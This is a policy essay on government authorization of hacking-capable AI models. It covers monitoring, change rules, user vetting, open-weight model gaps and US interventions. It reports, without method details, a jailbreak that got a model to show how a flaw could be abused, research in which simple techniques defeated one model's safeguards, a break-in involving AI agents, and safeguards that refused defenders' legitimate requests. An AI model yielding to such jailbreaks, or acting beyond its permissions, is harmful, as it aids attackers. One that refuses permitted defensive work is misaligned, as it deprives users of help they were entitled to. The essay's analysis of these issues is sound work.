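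Most of the delay can be time spent waiting for a review to start. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records an Amazon module that spent 377 days on the modules-in-process list, 329 of them before its review began. The review and the comments on it took the other 48 days, so faster reviewing would have saved at most that long. Celi, Calis and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, concede that validation has struggled to keep pace with software releases, and they are working on standard machine-readable formats for test evidence.

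The queue became a bigger problem on September 21, 2026, when certificates under the previous edition of the standard were due to move to a "historical" list. FedRAMP gave providers whose new modules were still waiting three options: switch to a different validated module, stay on the old one, or adopt the new one early. Providers had to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP left the choice to them, writing that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here."

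An authorization body for AI would face the same conflict the first time someone broke an approved safeguard. It should decide beforehand to let developers deploy a repair immediately and have assessors test it afterwards.

### What to watch between reviews

FedRAMP's providers also send scheduled reports. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, they list the agencies that use the service and any incidents, or attest that none occurred. After an incident, they add what they learned and what they plan to change.

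Providers also report on vulnerabilities. Most traditional providers have done this through monthly scans, which FedRAMP called "insufficient" in June. Under its new rules, providers must determine whether attackers can reach a flaw over the internet and exploit it. Without evidence to the contrary, they must assume that attackers can automate the attack. FedRAMP had planned to require this from June 2027, but moved the date up to December 7, 2026, after the government's cybersecurity agency issued a directive on faster patching. From March 7, 2027, providers that don't comply will lose their certification.

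Agencies that use a service are supposed to read its reports, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* includes rules for doing so. It is less clear how many agencies do, and an industry group complained in 2024 that several left continuous monitoring to other departments. An authorization body has no customers to help it read the reports, so it should make a named staff member responsible for each approved model.

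That person would need both data from the developer, such as the monthly counts of alerts, suspensions and reports in the example standard, and data collected independently. The body could open several ordinary customer accounts and send 300 prohibited requests through them every week, drawn from a hidden, changing set. A safeguard at the 1% limit would miss three of these on average. If the body opened an inquiry whenever the safeguard missed eight or more, a safeguard at that limit would trigger one by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the true miss rate rose to 4%, a single week's test would have about a 91% chance of triggering an inquiry.

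### Testing whether providers answer

Monitoring helps little if nobody responds to the warnings. In 2025, FedRAMP wrote to cloud providers about an emergency directive on compromised Cisco devices, and many messages never arrived because providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now tests the providers every quarter.

FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports the first test of the warning system, on March 9. Of 635 services, 80% responded, and 93% of those met the deadline, so about 74% of all services answered in time. The high-impact services, which handle the most sensitive data, responded more often (88%), but 12% of their responses were late. FedRAMP concluded that the system was working as intended. That conclusion is generous, since one in five services did not respond even though FedRAMP had announced the two-week window for the test in advance.

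In July the providers had a week to fill in a form, and 652 services (99%) responded, some of them late. FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten that did not, including one from Accenture's federal business. It gave them until August 4 to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certification the next day. This was the first test with immediate penalties, which probably explains much of the improvement. Practice may also have helped, and FedRAMP may have raised the response rate by sending repeated reminders, looking for other contacts and asking agencies to chase their suppliers.

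The authorization body should test whether a developer can act within hours of a safeguard failure, which a form due in a week does not show. It could call the developer's duty officer on a Sunday night, without notice, and ask for the cyber functions of a designated test account to be switched off. An acknowledgment within one hour and a working shutdown within four would be a reasonable standard to start with. The body should run the same kind of drill on its own staff, since it has to be able to receive the developer's reports at any hour.

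### A change policy for a cyber-capable model

The policy below assumes an authorized model that the developer keeps on its own servers. "Notify" means the developer may make the change unless the body objects. "Reassess" means the change waits for a decision, while the approved version remains available. As in the example standard, the numbers are starting points.

| Change | Response | Deadline | Reason |
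|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Reassess | Before release; the body has up to 30 days | Earlier test results may no longer hold |
| Weaker refusal rule | Reassess the affected safeguard only | Before the change; the body has one week | The change deliberately lets more through |
| New tool | Notify | Two weeks before launch, with the developer's test results | Most tools are harmless, but a few make the model a much better hacker |
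| Larger user group | Notify, if new users pass the same vetting | Two weeks before the number of users doubles | Monitoring has to grow with the number of users |
| Newly found safeguard bypass | Suspend the affected function | Within 24 hours of confirmation, unless a fix is already working | Attackers can share a working method immediately |

Assessors should reassess a model whenever its weights change, even if the developer calls the update small, because training for one purpose can weaken the model's refusals in other areas. The review needn't always take 30 days. If the first few days of testing show the same hacking ability as before, the assessors can spend the rest of their time on the safeguards.

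A developer can have good reasons for weakening a refusal rule, since security staff lose time when safeguards block harmless requests. The assessors would test only the kind of request the new rule affects. A week is long enough for the 300 or so attempts that the example standard would require. The developer could introduce a stricter rule immediately and give notice afterwards.

A new tool matters if it expands what the model can do or if the safeguards don't monitor its use. Calendar access is unlikely to be a concern. But a tool that runs code against outside systems might raise the model's hacking score, and a classifier that checks only the conversation could miss what the model sends through the tool. The developer should run the capability test with the tool attached. If the score rises noticeably, or if the monitoring doesn't cover the tool, the body would use the two weeks to order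 a reassessment.

A developer that adds users within one class needs only to give notice, because each new user passes the same checks. Extending a program from security vendors to students would require a new application, much as FedRAMP requires a new assessment for a change of class.

A bypass justifies suspension only when other people can repeat it, since the standard allows a miss rate just under 1%. The developer can keep the model available for other uses during a suspension. Anthropic, for example, could send all of Fable 5's cyber requests to its older fallback model until the repair worked. The assessors would then test the repair within a week. Even a partial suspension costs money, which gives the developer a reason to keep quiet about a bypass. To encourage reporting, the body could impose no penalty when the developer reports a bypass on time, and a heavy penalty when the developer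 knew about it but an outsider reported it first.

Small changes can also add up. If a safeguard starts with a miss rate of 0.5% and ten adjustments each add 0.1 percentage points, the rate rises to 1.5%, well over the limit, though no single adjustment looked serious. Assessors should therefore compare each version with the last one they fully tested, and the developer should have to apply for a full reassessment every six months even if it has reported only minor changes.

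The developer would sort its own changes into categories, as under FedRAMP, because the body can't watch every engineer. The developer should choose the stricter category when in doubt, and the body should check a random sample of these choices.

The workload seems manageable if few changes need a full review. Suppose four developers each make one change a week, or 208 a year in total. Giving every change a 30-day review would occupy about 17 teams (208 × 30/365), more than twice the eight in the trial budget. But if a quarter of the changes need a one-week review and nearly all the rest need only a notice, the one-week reviews would occupy about one team (52 × 7/365), and the spare teams could do that work.

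### Weights that nobody can recall

None of this works once a developer has published the weights. The developer can't suspend a function or limit the number of users, and it will never learn which tools people have attached.

The Chinese company Z.ai recognized part of this in August 2026, when it announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after the release. Two weeks is very little time for partners to find flaws and for software makers to fix them. A body with power over such a release could require several months of hosted access before the weights are released, and it could still apply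 the change policy during that time.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits when its own safeguards look good. Even strong refusals would not have lasted, because users can train them out of a downloaded model.

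### How much time a refusal buys

Z.ai and other foreign developers would be outside the reach of any American authorization body. Holding back an American model achieves much less if attackers can download an equally capable one, so the benefit depends on how far open-weight models trail the model being held back.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months. UK AISI puts less weight on the network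 result because it rests on fewer tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

GLM-5.3 is newer and stronger. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark on finding known flaws, but was worse at building exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of several benchmarks and places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues instead compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, because both can build complete exploits without human help. Both claims can be true if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

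Some open-weight models are further behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly below the leading models. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. But attackers need only the best open-weight model, so the relevant gap is roughly four to seven months.

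While open models trail closed ones, each new generation of closed models gives defenders another few months' head start, and a flaw they fix in that time stays fixed. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in arguing that restricting the best closed models no longer matters much because open models are already useful enough for attacks. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues, although finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until someone patches it.

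The gap does affect when refusal is worthwhile. With the stricter assessment described earlier, a refusal was worthwhile if a wrong approval would do more than a quarter as much harm as a wrong refusal. Suppose the harm from a wrong approval would spread evenly over two years, but an equally capable open-weight model arrives after six months. The refusal then prevents only a quarter of the harm. If defenders went without such a model for the full two years, refusal would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did more harm than a wrong refusal.

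Defenders can switch to the open model too, which shrinks their loss. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help. If all defenders adapted as quickly as attackers, both sides of the comparison would shrink equally and the original threshold would still apply. A small hospital is unlikely to adapt that quickly, so the true threshold is probably somewhere in between.

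The body should therefore reopen its refusals when a comparable open-weight model appears. It can check for this itself, because it can test a downloaded model without anyone's permission. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The body could run its capability test on every strong open-weight model within two weeks of release, publish the score, and review any refusal or access limit on a hosted model that scores no higher than the open-weight one.

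## Vetting the users of restricted models

When an authorization limits a model to vetted defenders, somebody still has to decide who qualifies, which is a different job from judging the model. A few skilled hackers can test a model's capabilities, and the result is a single judgment for each model. Vetting means checking the identities, employers and work of thousands of people, and the results change when people switch jobs. Wrongly approving a model exposes everyone at once, whereas a wrongly admitted user has one account, which the developer can close. A government could therefore delegate either job without the other.

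### How the two programs admit users

Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the newcomers included power, water and healthcare companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months before this expansion.

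Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the formal process applicants now go through. OpenAI has renamed Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak and divided it into two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default cap on users; answer due in two days |
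| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users; answer due in two weeks, but currently slower |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; no target time; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adults applying alone | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Standard safeguards stay on for the newest models |
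| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identity, and requires a paid plan and a physical security key for login. Organizations that want Anthropic's Red Team Access must prove their competence. An established security firm needs only one recognized credential, such as a recent credit for finding a published flaw or accreditation as a FedRAMP 3PAO. Anthropic therefore already relies on outside bodies to judge competence.

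Both companies restrict users to systems that those users own or have permission to test. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage. Neither company lets approved users pass their access on to customers, though Anthropic separately approves services in which a firm's staff use the model and customers see only the finished work. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some organizations are exempt.

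### Refusal and removal

Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* included an appeal form and said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. The current rules don't describe an appeal process, although Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* still mentions appeals for ID checks. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

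OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The company once removed some individual users after correcting an error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing OpenAI's ID check and still being refused. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the refusal, but the researcher had no way to find out.

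Neither company states in its rules how many applicants it refuses or how often its decisions are wrong. OpenAI does not list the regions where Daybreak is unavailable. One of its criteria, an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," is very vague. In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organization, including a customer base made up mainly of military or police agencies and the risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over access. By December it had removed this list from the page.

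Mistaken refusals matter because attackers are probably a small minority of applicants. If 10,000 people apply and 50 of them plan to misuse the model, a check that stops 80% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants will turn away 40 attackers and about 498 honest people. About 93% of the people refused will be honest, and ten attackers will still get access. Even a fairly accurate check therefore needs an appeal process for honest people who are refused and monitoring to catch attackers who are approved.

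### How the United States vets people who handle anthrax

The Federal Select Agent Program has controlled access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and ricin, since 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together.

A laboratory first registers with the program. Each person who will handle the material then submits fingerprints and a form, which an official at the laboratory reviews and signs. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describes the check that follows. Analysts search criminal, immigration, mental health and terrorism records for grounds for refusal set by Congress. These include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, and, for people who are not permanent residents, citizenship of a country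 the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The FBI reports the result, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture grants or denies access. If the police later arrest an approved person, the FBI gets an automatic notice.

By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 of these assessments and found grounds for refusal in 500, or 0.6%. The Federal Select Agent Program reported 18 refusals for all of 2024, seven of them because the person was in the country unlawfully. The low rate does not show that the check is lax, because laboratories are unlikely to put forward someone they expect to fail.

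The Federal Select Agent Program reports on its inspections fairly quickly, taking an average of 19 business days in 2025 to send a laboratory its final report. Registration can take much longer. In 2024 the program had twelve applications pending from earlier years and received three more. It approved seven, so at least five of the older ones went the whole year without approval. For the personal check, the FBI still accepted neither electronic fingerprints nor electronic signatures in 2024, and applicants had to initial every page of the form.

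The program reports that since 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among workers and no known illness among the public, but there have been serious lapses. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept working with anthrax for years after the program's checks began, and died in 2008 before any trial. In 2015 the Pentagon learned that an Army laboratory in Utah had spent years shipping live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. A search of official records can find a past conviction, but it would not have caught a scientist with a clean record or a faulty laboratory procedure.

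### Why software is different

Someone who wants to misuse anthrax has to get it out of a laboratory, and the program must approve each transfer between laboratories in advance, as it did 231 times in 2024. An approved user of an AI model can work from anywhere, run hundreds of copies at once and share a login in seconds. Vetting users before they get access therefore does much less to prevent misuse of AI models than of anthrax.

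Monitoring software users is easier than monitoring laboratories. The program made 196 inspections in 2024 for 230 registered laboratories, fewer than one each. A developer that keeps records can examine every request and close an account within minutes. An AI program can therefore admit people more readily if it monitors them more closely afterwards and the model stays on the developer's servers.

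The FBI also requires applicants to be in the United States. That makes sense for laboratories located there, but a similar rule for AI models would exclude every defender abroad.

### The people who are hardest to vet

Large companies are the easiest applicants to check. They have registration numbers, security certificates and annual reports, and can assign someone to the paperwork. Glasswing members have an even easier process, because Anthropic moved them into its highest tier without requiring a new approval for current models. A competitor applying today has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain which of its tasks Red Team Access does not cover.

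Volunteers maintain much of the software inside those companies' products. Anthropic acknowledged in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that these volunteers may lack the means to defend their projects, and offered $35 million in credits to organizations that help them. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, but that tier includes Mythos 5.2 and covers confirming and fixing flaws, which is most of what a maintainer needs. OpenAI gives individuals less. Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, so a volunteer gets fewer refusals only on older models.

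Whether defenders abroad get access depends on American decisions as well as their own records. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than fifteen countries, but later that month the US government's limits on foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw its models from everyone. Excluding foreign maintainers also hurts Americans, because a programmer in Brazil who fixes a shared library protects everyone who uses it.

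### Does restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

A criminal can use an open-weight model or a stolen account without applying for access, while an honest defender has to wait for an answer. According to CEPA, a policy institute, OpenAI's position is that attackers will adopt whatever tools they can get, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders faster. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) goes further, arguing that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies and draws money and attention away from patching and building sturdier systems.

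The reply is that restriction also hinders attackers. Without it, anyone with a credit card could use the strongest model to break into computer systems, including criminals who lack the skill to get the same results from a weaker one. The Stimson Center itself concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

The harm vetting does to defenders depends mostly on how it works. A two-day check delays an honest applicant only briefly, but an unexplained refusal could deny her capabilities that open models won't match for four to seven months, the current lead of the best closed models. The objection is therefore strong against slow or unexplained decisions but weak against identity checks themselves.

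Some defenders can also benefit without using the model directly. Anthropic considers the risk much lower when a user receives only a specific output, such as a patch, and cannot give the model instructions. A trusted organization could therefore run the model for people who would not pass the vetting.

### Public criteria, private accounts

The authorization body could take over the rules and the appeals, and leave the daily work to developers. The deadlines below are suggestions.

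| Task | Who does it | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The body | It publishes the evidence it accepts for each tier and every ground for refusal. |
| Identity checks and accounts | The developer | It applies the criteria, answers within two days for the lowest tier, and gives a reason for each refusal. |
| Monitoring and suspension | The developer | It can suspend an account at once, and explains why within a week unless that would help an attacker. |
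| Appeals | The body | A panel with no ties to the developer hears both sides and decides within ten working days. |
| Published figures | Both | The developer reports applications, refusals and suspensions. The body reports how many it reversed. |

Developers should manage user accounts because they hold the usage records and can act within minutes. A public body that stored every defender's passport and prompts would also be an attractive target for spies. But a developer should not write the access criteria alone, because it may be tempted to favor large customers or refuse a competitor's partners.

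The Select Agent Program is a useful model for the criteria because applicants can read the grounds for refusal before they apply, but the grounds would need to change. Someone who used marijuana within the past year can't handle anthrax, even in a state where marijuana is legal, yet this is weak evidence that he would misuse an AI model. A hacking conviction is much stronger evidence, though a panel should still be able to consider how long ago it was.

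The panel could handle the appeals. In the earlier example, developers refused about 540 of 10,000 applicants. If half of those refused appealed and each case took one person a day, the appeals would take 270 working days, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. Complicated cases would take longer. Honest applicants would probably appeal more often than attackers, so the panel's time would be well spent.

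Every developer could also accept an approval made under shared criteria, so that a researcher would not have to prove the same facts twice. One company's refusal should not apply at the others, because a mistake would then shut someone out everywhere.

Developers will worry that the panel could force them to admit someone who later attacks a hospital. They should keep the power to suspend any user on new evidence, even one the panel admitted, and the body should take public responsibility for its rulings. Companies could agree to all this by contract, without waiting for a new law.

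### An unpaid maintainer in Nairobi

A programmer in Nairobi might spend her evenings maintaining a library for unpacking compressed files. She might have no company affiliation or security certifications, even though 150 software packages depend on her code.

Anthropic's generally available models can already search her own code for flaws, but she needs Defense Access when their safeguards stop her from confirming that a flaw is real. More than 100 packages depend on her code, which meets the threshold in Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship* for six free months of Claude Ultra. Users of that plan can apply for Defense Access. She would then need a passport, a phone with a camera and a description of her work. For Daybreak Blue, she would also have to buy a security key, and OpenAI would have to offer the program in Kenya. She could not apply under the Select Agent rules, because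 she is outside the United States and has no registered laboratory to put her forward.

If Anthropic refused her today, she could try again in a week, perhaps without knowing what to change. Under the split system, she would get a reason for the refusal. If the ID software could not read her passport, the panel could check it on a video call. If Anthropic doubted that she ran the library, the panel could ask her to post a code word in its official repository.

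Running a library does not prove that someone is honest, however. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across the internet. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of winning the trust of the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer. He would have passed any test based on contributions to the project. An ID check would have made it harder for him to hide his identity, though a government can give its agents real passports in false names. The body should therefore limit individual users to their own projects at first, and the developer should watch for attempts to use the model on anyone else's systems.

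A refusal would be hardest to overturn if it were based on the risk that her government could force her to hand over her login. She can't disprove that with a document, and the panel might have to uphold the refusal. The panel could still refer her to an open-source foundation that would run the model on her library and send her the patches. She would get much of the benefit without an account, but would still have only her evenings to review the patches.

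## Giving the body legal power and independence from politics

Developers could adopt shared rules for vetting users by contract, but a company that intended to ignore an authorization body's refusal would never sign. The body therefore needs legal authority to stop a release. As of early December 2026, no American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. The federal government has nevertheless restricted access to American models three times this year, once with an export-control order and twice by request.

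### A voluntary preview with a secret threshold

On June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced hacking skills. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The government measures models' hacking ability with classified tests, and the NSA's director decides which ones are "covered frontier models."
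2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

Trump's AI cybersecurity order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," so the review process ends without a decision, and a developer could release its model whatever the government found. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order still sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release.

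The government wanted to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The last aim explains why the preview is voluntary, since the order also criticizes "overly burdensome regulation."

Officials finished the detailed framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the next day that officials had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public didn't know the threshold or the names of the trusted partners. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions*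 (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold. The example standard given earlier publishes the required score and hides only the flaws in the test. If the threshold is secret, a developer can't predict whether its next model will count, and nobody outside can check whether two companies were treated the same. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out.

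### Three times the government stepped in

The White House first intervened before the order, when Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos Preview and the White House said no, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Anthropic complied, although Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal say. He cites Neil Chilson, a technology policy researcher, who thought this refusal did little harm but worried about the precedent, because informal decisions favor companies with connections. Anthropic later expanded Project Glasswing on June 2, the day Trump signed the order.

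The second intervention was much harsher. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could abuse a flaw, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*. One official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, a remark repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models gave attackers just as much help.

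Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it shut down both models for everyone.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, explains the legal basis for Lutnick's letter. The letter was an export-control directive that cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the directive applied to Anthropic's employees. The act also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review.

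On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "more than 100 American institutions," a phrase quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 5*. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" on risks he didn't specify, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Commerce lifted the rest of the directive on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile built a new filter against the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department's AI testers had checked the filter. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the government had helped "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Less than a month earlier, the president had stated in his order that it did not create any such approval.

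The third intervention came in late June, when the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, giving the model to a small group of partners first, but said it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. Even some of the president's allies objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril."

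### The argument that this is informal licensing

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and now works for OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written during the suspension, he argues that developers of the strongest models need the government's explicit approval in practice, whatever the order says. He compares this with the Food and Drug Administration, where the law lists the grounds for refusing a drug. The agency must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Anthropic had no such list, explanation or appeal. Ball couldn't establish which officials had known of the jailbreak, how serious it was, or exactly what they had asked Anthropic to do.

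Ball thinks elected officials should still settle questions of fairness and decide how much risk the public will accept. But judging the severity of a jailbreak takes technical knowledge. The officials who made that judgment had little time or technical background, and they already disliked the company. Ball would give such judgments to private bodies under public oversight.

His employer would be subject to whatever rules follow, so he has an interest in the debate, but people with very different politics agree with much of his diagnosis. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement worse than formal licensing because companies can't trace or dispute a decision. The progressive Center for American Progress described it as licensing without authority from Congress.

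The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had justified releasing Fable 5 by the strength of its safeguards, and a large company had just reported a way around them. There was no shared scale for rating jailbreaks, and officials say they asked for a pause before giving an order. An authorization body that needed 30 days to decide could not have helped that evening.

But the directive didn't fit the danger, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. As written, it would have cut off users such as a hospital in France while leaving criminals in the United States with access. The government treated a faulty safeguard as an export problem because it had an export law available. A law written for AI models could have let it suspend the faulty function for everyone and leave the rest running.

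### One company, two court rulings

The directive came during another dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

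Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about similar designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

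Every developer can influence its own models, so the government could use the reasoning that the appeals court accepted against any developer it disliked. The California ruling is more encouraging, but proving retaliation requires evidence of officials' motives, which is often hard to get.

The dispute also affects supposedly voluntary requests. RUSI points out that a company the government has just designated a risk cannot easily refuse to give it an early look at its next model. A licensing body would have the same power over developers if its law let it refuse a model on any national security ground. The law should instead list the dangers that justify a refusal and the tests that establish them.

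### Three proposals for a new law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, has the most detailed published text of the current proposals. Members of both parties introduced it in July. They want a single national standard instead of differing state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, the *FRONTIER Act* page on LegiScan, a bill tracker, listed it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

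Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a different bill that month but had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on its terms, which was based on aides and others close to the talks. Anthropic circulated a third proposal privately until Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

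| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | A private assessor that the developer retains | Negotiators disagree | Outside evaluators |
| Do assessors need a license? | Yes, from the Commerce Department | Not settled | No |
| Who can block a release? | The commerce secretary | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | A court, at the government's request |
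| On what proof? | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one is enough at first | A judgment that the model is unsafe; details not settled | Proof to the court of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What happens to state law? | States lose power over developers' transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | The bill would override state AI laws | The bill would override some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

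It isn't clear that the Senate bill would cover hacking at all. Cruz described the talks as being about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The assessment rules in the House bill apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each must hire a licensed assessor and give it unredacted records. The assessor must report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the government sees it.

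The developer still chooses its assessor, much as factories in Gujarat chose the auditors who reported false readings. The assessor's independence would therefore depend heavily on the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department would have to write. The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. Few organizations might accept the work without some protection, but this leaves a lenient assessor with much less to lose. The main remaining penalty is losing the license. The department must revoke it if a model that the assessor verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the assessor had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it.

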